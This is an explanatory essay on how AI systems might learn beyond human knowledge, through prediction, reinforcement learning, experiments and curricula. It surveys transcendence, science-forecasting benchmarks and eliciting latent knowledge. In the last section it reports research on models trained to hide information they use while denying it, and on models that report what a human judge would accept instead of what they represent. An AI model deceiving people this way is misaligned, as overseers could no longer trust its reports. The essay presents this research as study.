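# How AI systems could learn what humans do not know: prediction, reinforcement learning, experiments and curricula compared

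## What counts as knowledge beyond human knowledge, and the ways to learn it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system acquires its abilities from data or practice rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. This raises the question of how such a system could know something that nobody has written down.

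*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) rejects a respectable argument that a system trained to predict human text can't learn what humans don't know. According to this argument, the best possible predictor of a text would be an exact copy of whatever produced it, and a copy contains nothing that the original lacks. Whether the argument holds depends partly on the kind of new knowledge in question, and also on how the system learns. Besides prediction, a system can learn by trial and error, by running experiments, or by working through tasks in an order chosen by a person or a program.

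### Three kinds of new knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, combined findings from two sets of medical articles that did not refer to each other. One set reported that fish oil in the diet changes the blood, for instance making it less viscous. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, can have unusually viscous blood. Together the findings implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but nobody had published the idea. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) lists seven such finds from ten years of work. Another of them linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen medical groups later reported results consistent with the link.

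This is knowledge that existing records imply but nobody has drawn out. There could be a great deal of it, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of articles. A thousand specialties, for example, make about half a million pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser point out that nobody can tell whether an idea had already occurred to someone privately. They could check only the public record, so they could establish only that an idea was new in print. The same limit applies to machine discoveries.

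Other knowledge requires computation but hardly any records. The product of two large primes determines its factors, yet finding them may take more work than anyone can do. The rules of Go likewise determine which strategies win, and a set of axioms determines what one can prove from it. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives the human example of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. The usual machine example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games.

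Then there is knowledge that only a new measurement can supply. Swanson's hypothesis is a good illustration, because reading could take it no further. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil, twelve a day. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time in the cold before an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven fish-oil patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs on its own, against one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson's inference had been about Raynaud patients generally, and it took the trial to separate the two groups. (These are small numbers with borderline p-values, so even here more measurement would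 have helped.)

The boundaries between the three are not sharp. If physicists know the equations that govern a molecule, computation could in principle give its shape, but chemists measure the shape because computing it takes too much computing power. People also disagree about how much of what we don't know requires new measurements. Byrnes attributes to Quintin Pope, another writer on AI risk, the view that new data is the bottleneck, so that one could gauge an AI's progress past human knowledge by counting the datasets it gathers. Byrnes thinks this is badly wrong, because some scientists get far more lasting progress out of each measurement than others do, and because in neuroscience, Byrnes's own field, the data one needs is often already in published papers that nobody analysed well. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement. Swanson's finds support it, but the trial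 is still necessary.

### How thinking can count as learning

Computation may seem an odd source of knowledge, because if the axioms already contain the theorem, it is unclear what a mathematician learns by proving it. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, treats this as a general paradox about minds. People learn by explaining things to themselves, running thought experiments, drawing analogies and reasoning, all without any new information from outside.

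Lombrozo gives the example of a driver who knows that today is Wednesday and that a certain parking lot should be avoided on Wednesdays, but who may still drive straight into it. Once the driver combines the two facts, they can use the conclusion to decide where to drive, make further inferences, or write a message to a colleague, which the separate premises didn't allow. The driver already had the information, but not in a form they could use. Lombrozo compares combining the facts to rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits, which keeps the number the same but makes column addition possible.

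On this account, minds need to learn by thinking because their time and memory are limited. A mind without those limits would draw every consequence of a fact on first hearing it. Humans and AI systems can't, and they don't know in advance which consequences they will want, so they work them out on demand. Deduction from true premises gives true conclusions, but explanation and simulation can give false ones, because they are only as reliable as the habits of thought behind them.

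Finzi and colleagues make a mathematical version of the same point. The standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. One of them, Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Applying a fixed procedure $f$ to $x$ can add no more than roughly the length of $f$ itself:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + O(1)$$

By this measure AlphaZero's network contains almost nothing beyond the rules of the game and a short training program, which can't be the whole story about something that plays better than any person. So Finzi and colleagues put a time limit on the observer. Among all the models $P$ that run within the limit, take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

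$$\min_P \; |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term, the length of the best model, is called epiplexity and measures the structure that this observer can learn. The second term measures what still looks like noise to the observer. Computation can increase both terms.

They tested this on cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a simple rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, the output looked random to the models and they learned essentially nothing. With rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run,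 so computing for longer does not by itself produce something worth learning. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for anything else.

### Facts, skills and concepts

New knowledge can be a fact, a skill or a concept. A fact is something people can state and record, such as the result of the fish-oil trial. A skill is an ability to do something, which a program that teaches itself an Atari game has even if nobody can describe what it does. A new concept divides up a subject in a way that makes many facts easier to find and many skills easier to learn.

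The last of these matters most to Byrnes. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that storing information is different from building knowledge. Byrnes imagines a country of geniuses, sealed off from the world for a century, that develops whole new sciences and schools of philosophy, which no amount of note-taking could achieve. A commenter replied that a system would surely have learned something if its database filled up with the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody had written yet. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the system would produce those contents.

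Some evidence suggests that machines can have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal workings for chess concepts absent from human play, then taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters got better at choosing AlphaZero's move in such positions, which is more direct evidence that the concepts can be taught than that they are good chess.

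### Four ways to learn

Each method differs from the others in what it starts from and in what tells the learner that it has gone wrong.

| Method | What goes in | What corrects the learner | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised learning | Data with some parts hidden, and no human labels | The hidden parts | A predictor |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Situations in which the system can act | A reward for what it did | A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions |
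| Active experimentation | Past results and a set of possible experiments | The outcome of the experiment it chose | A better estimate of the unknown, and a choice of what to try next |
| Curriculum | A supply of training tasks | The learner's progress on them | A selection and order of tasks |

Self-supervised learning on text trains a model to predict a hidden word. On images, it can train the model to predict a hidden patch of the picture, as *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes. Language models usually predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if it was 1/100. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a language model's training, consists of training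 on this prediction task on an enormous scale. When the text is human, pretraining is a form of imitative learning, which is learning to produce what some source would produce. The same method also works with non-human sources, such as readings from an instrument.

*Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022) defines reinforcement learning (RL) as a method in which an agent interacts with an environment to learn a policy that maximises its reward. RL could take a system past human knowledge because whoever sets the reward only needs a way to score answers and doesn't have to know the right one. A checker is a procedure that scores answers, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or the rules of a game.

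Active experimentation lets the learner decide what to find out. Often the choice is an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself instead of observing whatever values it happens to take, as the doctors did when they assigned the capsules. A common way to choose is to prefer the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) equates with the expected drop in uncertainty about the unknown:

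$$\text{gain}(\xi) = H(\theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid h, \xi, y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $\xi$ the next experiment, $y$ its result and $h$ the record so far. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about $\theta$ in bits, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ averages over the possible results. Suppose $\theta$ could be any of eight equally likely values, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. An experiment that splits the eight values into two groups of four gains 1 bit, and three successive halvings identify $\theta$. An experiment that tests whether $\theta$ is one particular value gains only 0.54 bits on average.

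A curriculum decides what another method learns from, and when. Unlike the other methods, it supplies no answers and doesn't directly correct the learner. There is some reason to think order matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. The second version was harder to predict, and given enough computing power, the models learned more structure from it. This supports curricula only indirectly, because the experiment changed the order within each record, while a curriculum mostly changes the order of tasks.

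These methods can be combined. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the usual recipe for language models as prediction followed by RL, and a curriculum can be used in either stage. Some researchers merge prediction and RL. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before guessing the next token and earns a reward only if the guess is right. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is the amount by which a short piece of reasoning raises the probability of the token that actually follows. Both methods learn by trial and error, using the text to score the model's attempts.

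AI systems that choose experiments can also be built with either prediction or reinforcement learning. One can train a model to predict the outcomes of possible experiments and use those predictions to choose among them. One can also train an agent with reward. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) covers agents that practise on simulated experiments before they choose real ones. This practice makes an agent better at choosing experiments, but it still has to learn about the world from the real ones.

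### Two tests for going beyond what people know

In 2019, Steven Byrnes defended the idea that self-supervised learning could take a system past human knowledge, and he proposed three conditions for this. Training must push the system to understand the world better than humans do, the system must be capable of that understanding, and people must have an interface for getting the knowledge out. His example is a journal article that reports how a treated cell looked under the microscope, with the description blanked out. The more biology a system understands, the better it can fill the blank, so training keeps pushing it to learn more even after it understands more than human biologists do. People can then get the knowledge out by writing a similar sentence about an experiment that nobody has run and having the system fill in the result.

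Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL and a Turing Award winner, focuses instead on the process of discovery. In his 2026 account, discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them and keeping what works. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and RL. The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several results or from a clear goal, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

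Byrnes later arrived at a similar trio (generation, selection and open-ended accumulation) and split selection into two kinds. A learner can judge its ideas by new outside evidence or by its own sense of whether they are coherent. Mathematicians relied on their own sense of coherence for centuries before proof-checking software existed. Swanson's hypothesis was very coherent but still needed outside evidence.

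A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. AlphaZero met Sutton's by varying its play, scoring the results and keeping what won. But its chess concepts stayed inside the network until Schut and colleagues extracted them, so for years it did not meet Byrnes's condition about an interface. A language model might meet Byrnes's condition but not Sutton's. It could correctly fill in a blank with something that its training text implies but nobody has written, without trying any alternatives.

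## How predicting human records can yield knowledge no human has

A journal article contains words that its author couldn't have chosen before making the observations it reports. In Byrnes's example, a biologist learned how a treated cell looked by looking at it, so the biologist and the cell together produced the sentence describing it. To predict such sentences perfectly, a model would have to include facts about cells that no biologist knows. The argument that a predictor of human text can only copy what people know leaves out the cell's part in producing the text.

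### Why the loss keeps falling past human level

The quantity that pretraining lowers is the loss, which is the average penalty per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $t$ tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose that after some particular context, each possible token $x$ really follows with probability $q(x)$. Then the expected penalty for that token has two parts:

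$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log_2 p(x)\right] = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the context doesn't fully determine the next token. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional loss from predicting the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when $p$ equals $q$ and, like the entropy, doesn't depend on what people know.

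Suppose treated cells either shrink or swell. Biologists think the two equally likely, but a mechanism nobody has worked out makes the cells shrink nine times out of ten. A model that also gives each outcome a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit when it predicts the word "shrink" or "swell" in an article. A model that learns the regularity from other articles has an average loss of only 0.47 bits. Training therefore keeps moving the model towards the mechanism even after its predictions match the biologists'.

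This shows what training favors, but not how much any model will learn. If an article of 5,000 tokens contains ten such words, learning the mechanisms behind all of them lowers the average loss by only about 0.001 bits per token. Learning grammar, phrasing and familiar facts lowers it much more, so a model of limited size will probably learn those first. The model also learns to predict what authors wrote, and authors make mistakes and leave out failed experiments. Training on an instrument's own readings would at least remove the authors' mistakes. Even if a model has learned the mechanism, people still need a way to extract it.

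The argument is harder to make when what the model predicts depends only on a person. A chess player chooses the next move, so predicting it perfectly means predicting the player's blunders too. Yet a model can learn to play better than anyone it learned from.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define transcendence as the case in which a model trained on the output of several experts earns a higher average reward than the best of them:

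$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model, $f_i$ is the $i$-th expert, and $R$ is the average reward on a set of test questions. They prove that plain imitation can't achieve this if all the experts answer the same questions equally often. A perfect imitator then behaves like an expert picked at random, so its reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

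*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways around this limit. Skill denoising cancels out mistakes that the experts make independently. Skill selection relies on whichever expert knows the topic. Skill generalization combines what different experts know into an answer that none of them had.

Denoising works through temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it picks an answer. At temperature $T$, the probability of answer $y$ becomes

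$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that in a chess position, players choose the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator also chooses the right move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.04 for each wrong one, so the model chooses the right move 0.16/0.28, or 57%, of the time. At temperature 0.1, it does so 99.7% of the time. Lowering the temperature in effect holds a vote among the players, which the right move wins even though most players missed it.

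Lowering the temperature also amplifies a mistake that many players share. Suppose 50% of them make a tempting but wrong capture, 30% find the right move and 20% play a third move. At temperature 0.5 the model plays the right move only 24% of the time, and near temperature 0 it almost always makes the capture.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested denoising on games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained small models to continue the written record of a game, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included moves and results but not the board, the rules or the ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

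At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of diversity, since they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. A vote among 1500 players won't correct their errors if they mostly miss the same things.

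Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders. A rating of 1500 is far below that of strong human players, so the model gained skill that its own sources lacked but many other people already had. Zhang and colleagues say that this gives no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

Selection can work even at temperature 1. Imagine a test with equal numbers of questions on law and cryptography. A lawyer gets 90% of the legal questions right and 30% of the others, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so each averages 60%. If both write equally about everything, a perfect imitator averages 60% as well. But if each of them writes 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both fields. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection requires

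$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s reward on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. In other words, people must tend to write more about the subjects they know better.

To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them already. They simulated experts who each knew part of the network and were wrong about the rest, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made mistakes independently, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. When the experts specialised and wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could get almost everything right even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts. However, some expert already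 knew the answer to practically every question.

### Joining facts that nobody has joined

Generalization is the route that could produce knowledge new to everyone. The classic example is Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The inference takes two steps, each supplied by a separate literature. If a model is trained to predict both literatures, its training data contains everything it needs to make the inference.

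A language model that has learned two facts from different experts may still fail to combine them. Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert one cluster of facts, this time without errors. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which fell within one expert's cluster. Then they tested it on two-step questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The model recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together.

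More two-step examples in training steadily raised the score. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised it slightly, to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped most, raising the score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out this step turns generalization into selection, because each half is known to some expert.

So training doesn't automatically give a model everything that its training text implies. The model may need to reason further when someone asks a question. Swanson's problem was also harder than the one in this experiment, because the test questions named the starting point and the two relations to follow, while Swanson had to work out which literatures were worth joining. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery".

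### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

We can test whether real models have drawn more from the literature than people have by asking both to forecast new experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, BrainBench, which uses 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each one, for instance from a decrease to an increase, and left the background and methods alone. The task is to tell the real abstract from the altered one.

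Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of each version, which is $2^L$ for the loss $L$ given above, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer a question. On average the models were right 81.4% of the time, while 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time. Among answers from people who rated themselves most expert on a given item, 66.2% were correct.

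The models probably hadn't memorised the abstracts. They did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier articles were more likely to have appeared in the training data as preprints. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

Surprisingly, a much smaller model matched the experts. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only on twenty years of neuroscience papers. It had 124 million parameters, at most about 1% of the size of the models in the original test, and it scored 63%. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained the same kind of model on papers spelled backwards, letter by letter. These models did as well as those trained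 on normal text, and the largest beat the experts.

Many results in neuroscience probably follow patterns spread thinly over thousands of earlier papers, and a predictor can absorb more of these papers than a person can read. It is hard to believe that such a small model instead reasons about neurons as a neuroscientist does. The backward models are weaker evidence for the first explanation than the small ones. Reversing the letters makes a text nearly unreadable to people but keeps all its information, so the experiment shows only that a model needn't read as people do. Models and people also mostly found different items difficult. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between models and experts, against 0.75 between one model and another.

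A forecast based on patterns can still be correct and new, but it works best when the result resembles earlier results. Luo and colleagues suggest that a finding a model predicts confidently may be only an incremental advance. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that the literature implies more than experts infer from it, but it provides little evidence about discoveries that break the pattern.

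Something similar seems to hold for social science. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between its predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

### Why later tests gave lower scores

The models look much worse on two tests from 2026. SciPredict, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

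*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) covers laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. One task is to rank thirteen versions of a chemical reaction, which differ only in one additive, by how much product they yield. Models had up to eight hours per task, with web access, scientific software and a graphics processor. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but safety filters stopped it on more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431.

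| Test | Models from | Task | Score from guessing | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench, Luo and colleagues | 2023 or earlier | Pick the real abstract out of two | 50% | 81.4% on average |
| SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues | up to late 2025 | Pick an option, write an answer or give a number | roughly 10–13% | 14–26% |
| Science Prediction Universe, Tu and colleagues | 2026 | Rank experiments by their outcome | 0 | 0.227–0.478 |

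Much of the difference comes from the format. Random guessing gets about half of BrainBench right. In SciPredict, only 40% of the questions offer options to choose from, and the rest need a written answer or a number within a set range. Human experts also scored lower on SciPredict, at 20% compared with 63% on BrainBench. They were different people in different fields, but their scores still suggest that SciPredict is a harder test.

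Even a single set of forecasts can fairly be reported as good or mediocre, depending on the format. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models forecast how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. But its forecasts shared only about half of their variance with the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.49$), and it underestimated the large changes.

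Mediocre forecasts can still save a lot of work. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would give, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea. (The TasteVal benchmark tests the choice of experiments more directly.)

Tu and colleagues avoided series in which the outcome simply rises or falls with one variable, and they chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs. This probably lowered the results. They also included 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments, chosen without using any model's score. Twelve of the thirteen model setups ranked these better than chance, which is perhaps the best evidence in any of these tests that the models aren't just finding or remembering published answers.

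Tools don't seem to explain much. Sehwag and colleagues turned web search off. Tu and colleagues allowed almost anything, and in their tests neither longer runs nor more tool calls went with better scores. GPT-6 Astra typically worked nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort and scored no higher. In the machine-learning forecasts, by contrast, more reasoning raised Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49, possibly because the model could see the code, so more thinking could bring it closer to the answer. Thinking longer about an additive doesn't help much if the model is wrong about what controls the yield.

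The laboratory forecasts also contained shared mistakes, which a vote can't remove. The models' rankings agreed with each other more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). The models often ranked outcomes as if they rose or fell steadily with temperature, concentration or another numerical condition. A quarter of their rankings followed such a condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. Averaging the models' rankings still gave a better score than the average single ranking, presumably because it removed the mistakes that the models didn't share.

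We can't tell from these tests whether forecasting has improved over time, because each used different questions and models. Within a single test, stronger models do better. Bansal and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.13 for the weakest of their five models. Training on past outcomes can matter even more than general strength. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two research ideas, using pairs with known results. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77%, above that of frontier models. Because guessing would score about 50%, part of the gain may come from learning how to answer at all.

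### Whether the models can explain their forecasts

If a model understands why an experiment should work, its explanation should make forecasts of the result more accurate. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 336 planned changes to machine-learning experiments. A DeepSeek model forecast the effect of each change from a description alone, from the description plus a model's explanation of why the change should matter, and from the description plus an explanation written for a different case.

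The study did not confirm that the explanations helped. For predictions of molecular toxicity, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations came from the same task and the same change with a different random seed, so they may have been close substitutes. But that doesn't explain why the matching ones were hardly better than the description alone. Both kinds made repeated forecasts about 60% more consistent, which could easily give a false impression of reliability.

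The forecaster could use a good explanation when it got one. In a separate set of 40 artificial cases, the researchers gave it the true mechanism, which they had written themselves, and its average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. A false explanation raised the error to 8.2. The DeepSeek model's explanations therefore probably contained little that the forecaster couldn't already get from the description. This supports the view that such forecasts rest more on patterns than on an understanding of mechanisms, though stronger models might do better.

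Tests seem to contradict each other on whether a model's confidence shows when to trust its forecasts. On BrainBench, the models were more often right when the two versions differed more in perplexity, so this difference worked as a measure of confidence. Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the rating. In the laboratory tests, the models' stated estimates of their own scores were usually too high and had almost no relation to their actual scores. A model's probabilities may well contain information that is missing from its statements about itself.

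The human experts in SciPredict were much better at this. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their predictions were right about 5% of the time when they thought this was impossible and about 80% of the time when they thought it was most feasible. The models also did better on the questions that the experts rated as feasible. In effect, the experts could tell which results follow from existing knowledge and which can only be learned by measurement.

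Two private tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* concern the same kind of battery electrolyte, a lithium salt dissolved in a single solvent, but the models did well on only one of them. When they ranked the solutions by how well they conduct ions, all thirteen setups scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked the solutions by the range of voltages each withstands, the scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07. Nobody had published either set of measurements. The existing chemistry literature was apparently enough to predict the first set. It may also imply the second, but if so, none of the models had worked that out.

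## What a trained predictor may not say or go on to learn

In BrainBench and similar tests, a model predicts how an experiment came out, so the best prediction is also the answer people want. For other questions, the two can differ. If someone asks a base model (a language model after pretraining and before any further training) how to cure Alzheimer's disease, the best prediction is whatever the author of such a text would write next, and no author knows the cure.

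### Getting the answer out

A commenter made this objection in 2019, under the post in which Byrnes argued that self-supervised learning could go beyond human knowledge. The commenter wrote that a model trained on medical textbooks would output what people have said about curing Alzheimer's rather than a cure. Byrnes answered with the example of the treated cell. The commenter accepted that filling in such blanks might teach a model more biology than people know, but thought the model would use this knowledge only to continue text the way its training data does. If human writing on a topic is unreliable, the model learns to be unreliable about it too.

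Each was right about a different kind of sentence. Suppose the evidence in a model's training data makes it 90% likely that protein A causes Alzheimer's, but 95% of review articles name protein B as the cause. When a report begins "We removed protein A, and the animals' memory", the next words depend on what the researchers observed, so the model predicts best by using the evidence. The model predicts best by naming protein B when a review begins "The main cause of Alzheimer's is", because the next words depend on the author's opinion.

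This suggests asking for experimental results rather than cures, but then someone has to think of the right experiment. The commenter also thought that finding a cure would take a long search through many logical steps, which a text predictor wouldn't carry out. Byrnes expected that such systems would come to include search. That looks like the better guess now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, though they learn to do this partly through RL.

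Byrnes agreed that extraction was a hard and open problem, and suggested two remedies. One was to create a context that signals deeper truth, for instance by adding a special marker to the fifty clearest and most insightful journal articles and then to the question. The other was to stop using text prediction after training and build a separate interface to the model's internal picture of the world. Byrnes had no idea what such an interface would look like, and later lost enthusiasm for the whole direction.

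Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first remedy in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator it would satisfy, then ask the trained model to satisfy an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. In one experiment, they trained a small model only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased answers, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model had scored 82% before this training, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop.

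In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward was 1 for rightly disagreeing and between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly agreeing, and a label in the prompt gave the reward for wrongly agreeing. With the label set to 0, which training had never used, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, against 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine runs failed to improve. Training had already included labels below 1, where rightly disagreeing earned more than wrongly agreeing, so the model didn't need to extrapolate far. A model given a label for truths that no human knows would have to extrapolate much further.

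The second remedy belongs to a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Harris and colleagues explain that the original statement of the problem contrasts two ways a model could learn to answer questions. It could become a "direct translator", which reports what the model's internal workings represent, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence the judge can see. If people reward only the answers that look right to them, the simulator does at least as well as the translator in training.

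One way around this is to avoid human judgments altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. For items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, such as true or false, they look for the labelled set $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $D_{-i}$ is the set without item $i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term is high if the labels follow a concept the model has already learned, because the model can then guess each label from the others. The second term stops the search from labelling everything "true".

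They tried this on pairs of blog posts, where the task was to pick the one written by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with the correct labels, and did much worse with labels from people. Better-than-human prediction had given the model an ability that human teaching would have hidden.

The method can only find concepts that stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. Worse, something other than truth may stand out more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by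 leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues tested some methods that come close to Byrnes's separate interface. These methods read a model's internal activity as it processes a claim followed by "yes" and then by "no", and look for a direction in which the two versions get confident and opposite values. They found no method that was reliable when other features were more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly. They used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. But the first difficulty is to be expected with Alzheimer's, because experts' beliefs about the disease appear throughout the training text, while the truth may be only faintly implied.

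A simple change to a model's context sometimes reveals what it knows better than examining its internals does. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the fact that the user was a woman, while denying that they had it. The techniques that did best in all their settings involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The researchers could check whether they had recovered the secret because they had planted it. If a model produced a new theory of Alzheimer's, they would have no known answer to compare it with and would need to test the theory some other way.

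### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Sutton thinks that a pure generator can't do this testing. In a speech in June 2026, he argued that good output from generative AI usually owes its quality to the material the system learned from, while truly new output goes beyond that material. When the question is factual, people call such new output hallucination. The Decoder reports that he compared these systems to the paper in an old joke, whose good parts aren't new and whose new parts aren't good. A generator may well produce a valuable idea, but the idea is lost unless something recognises its value.

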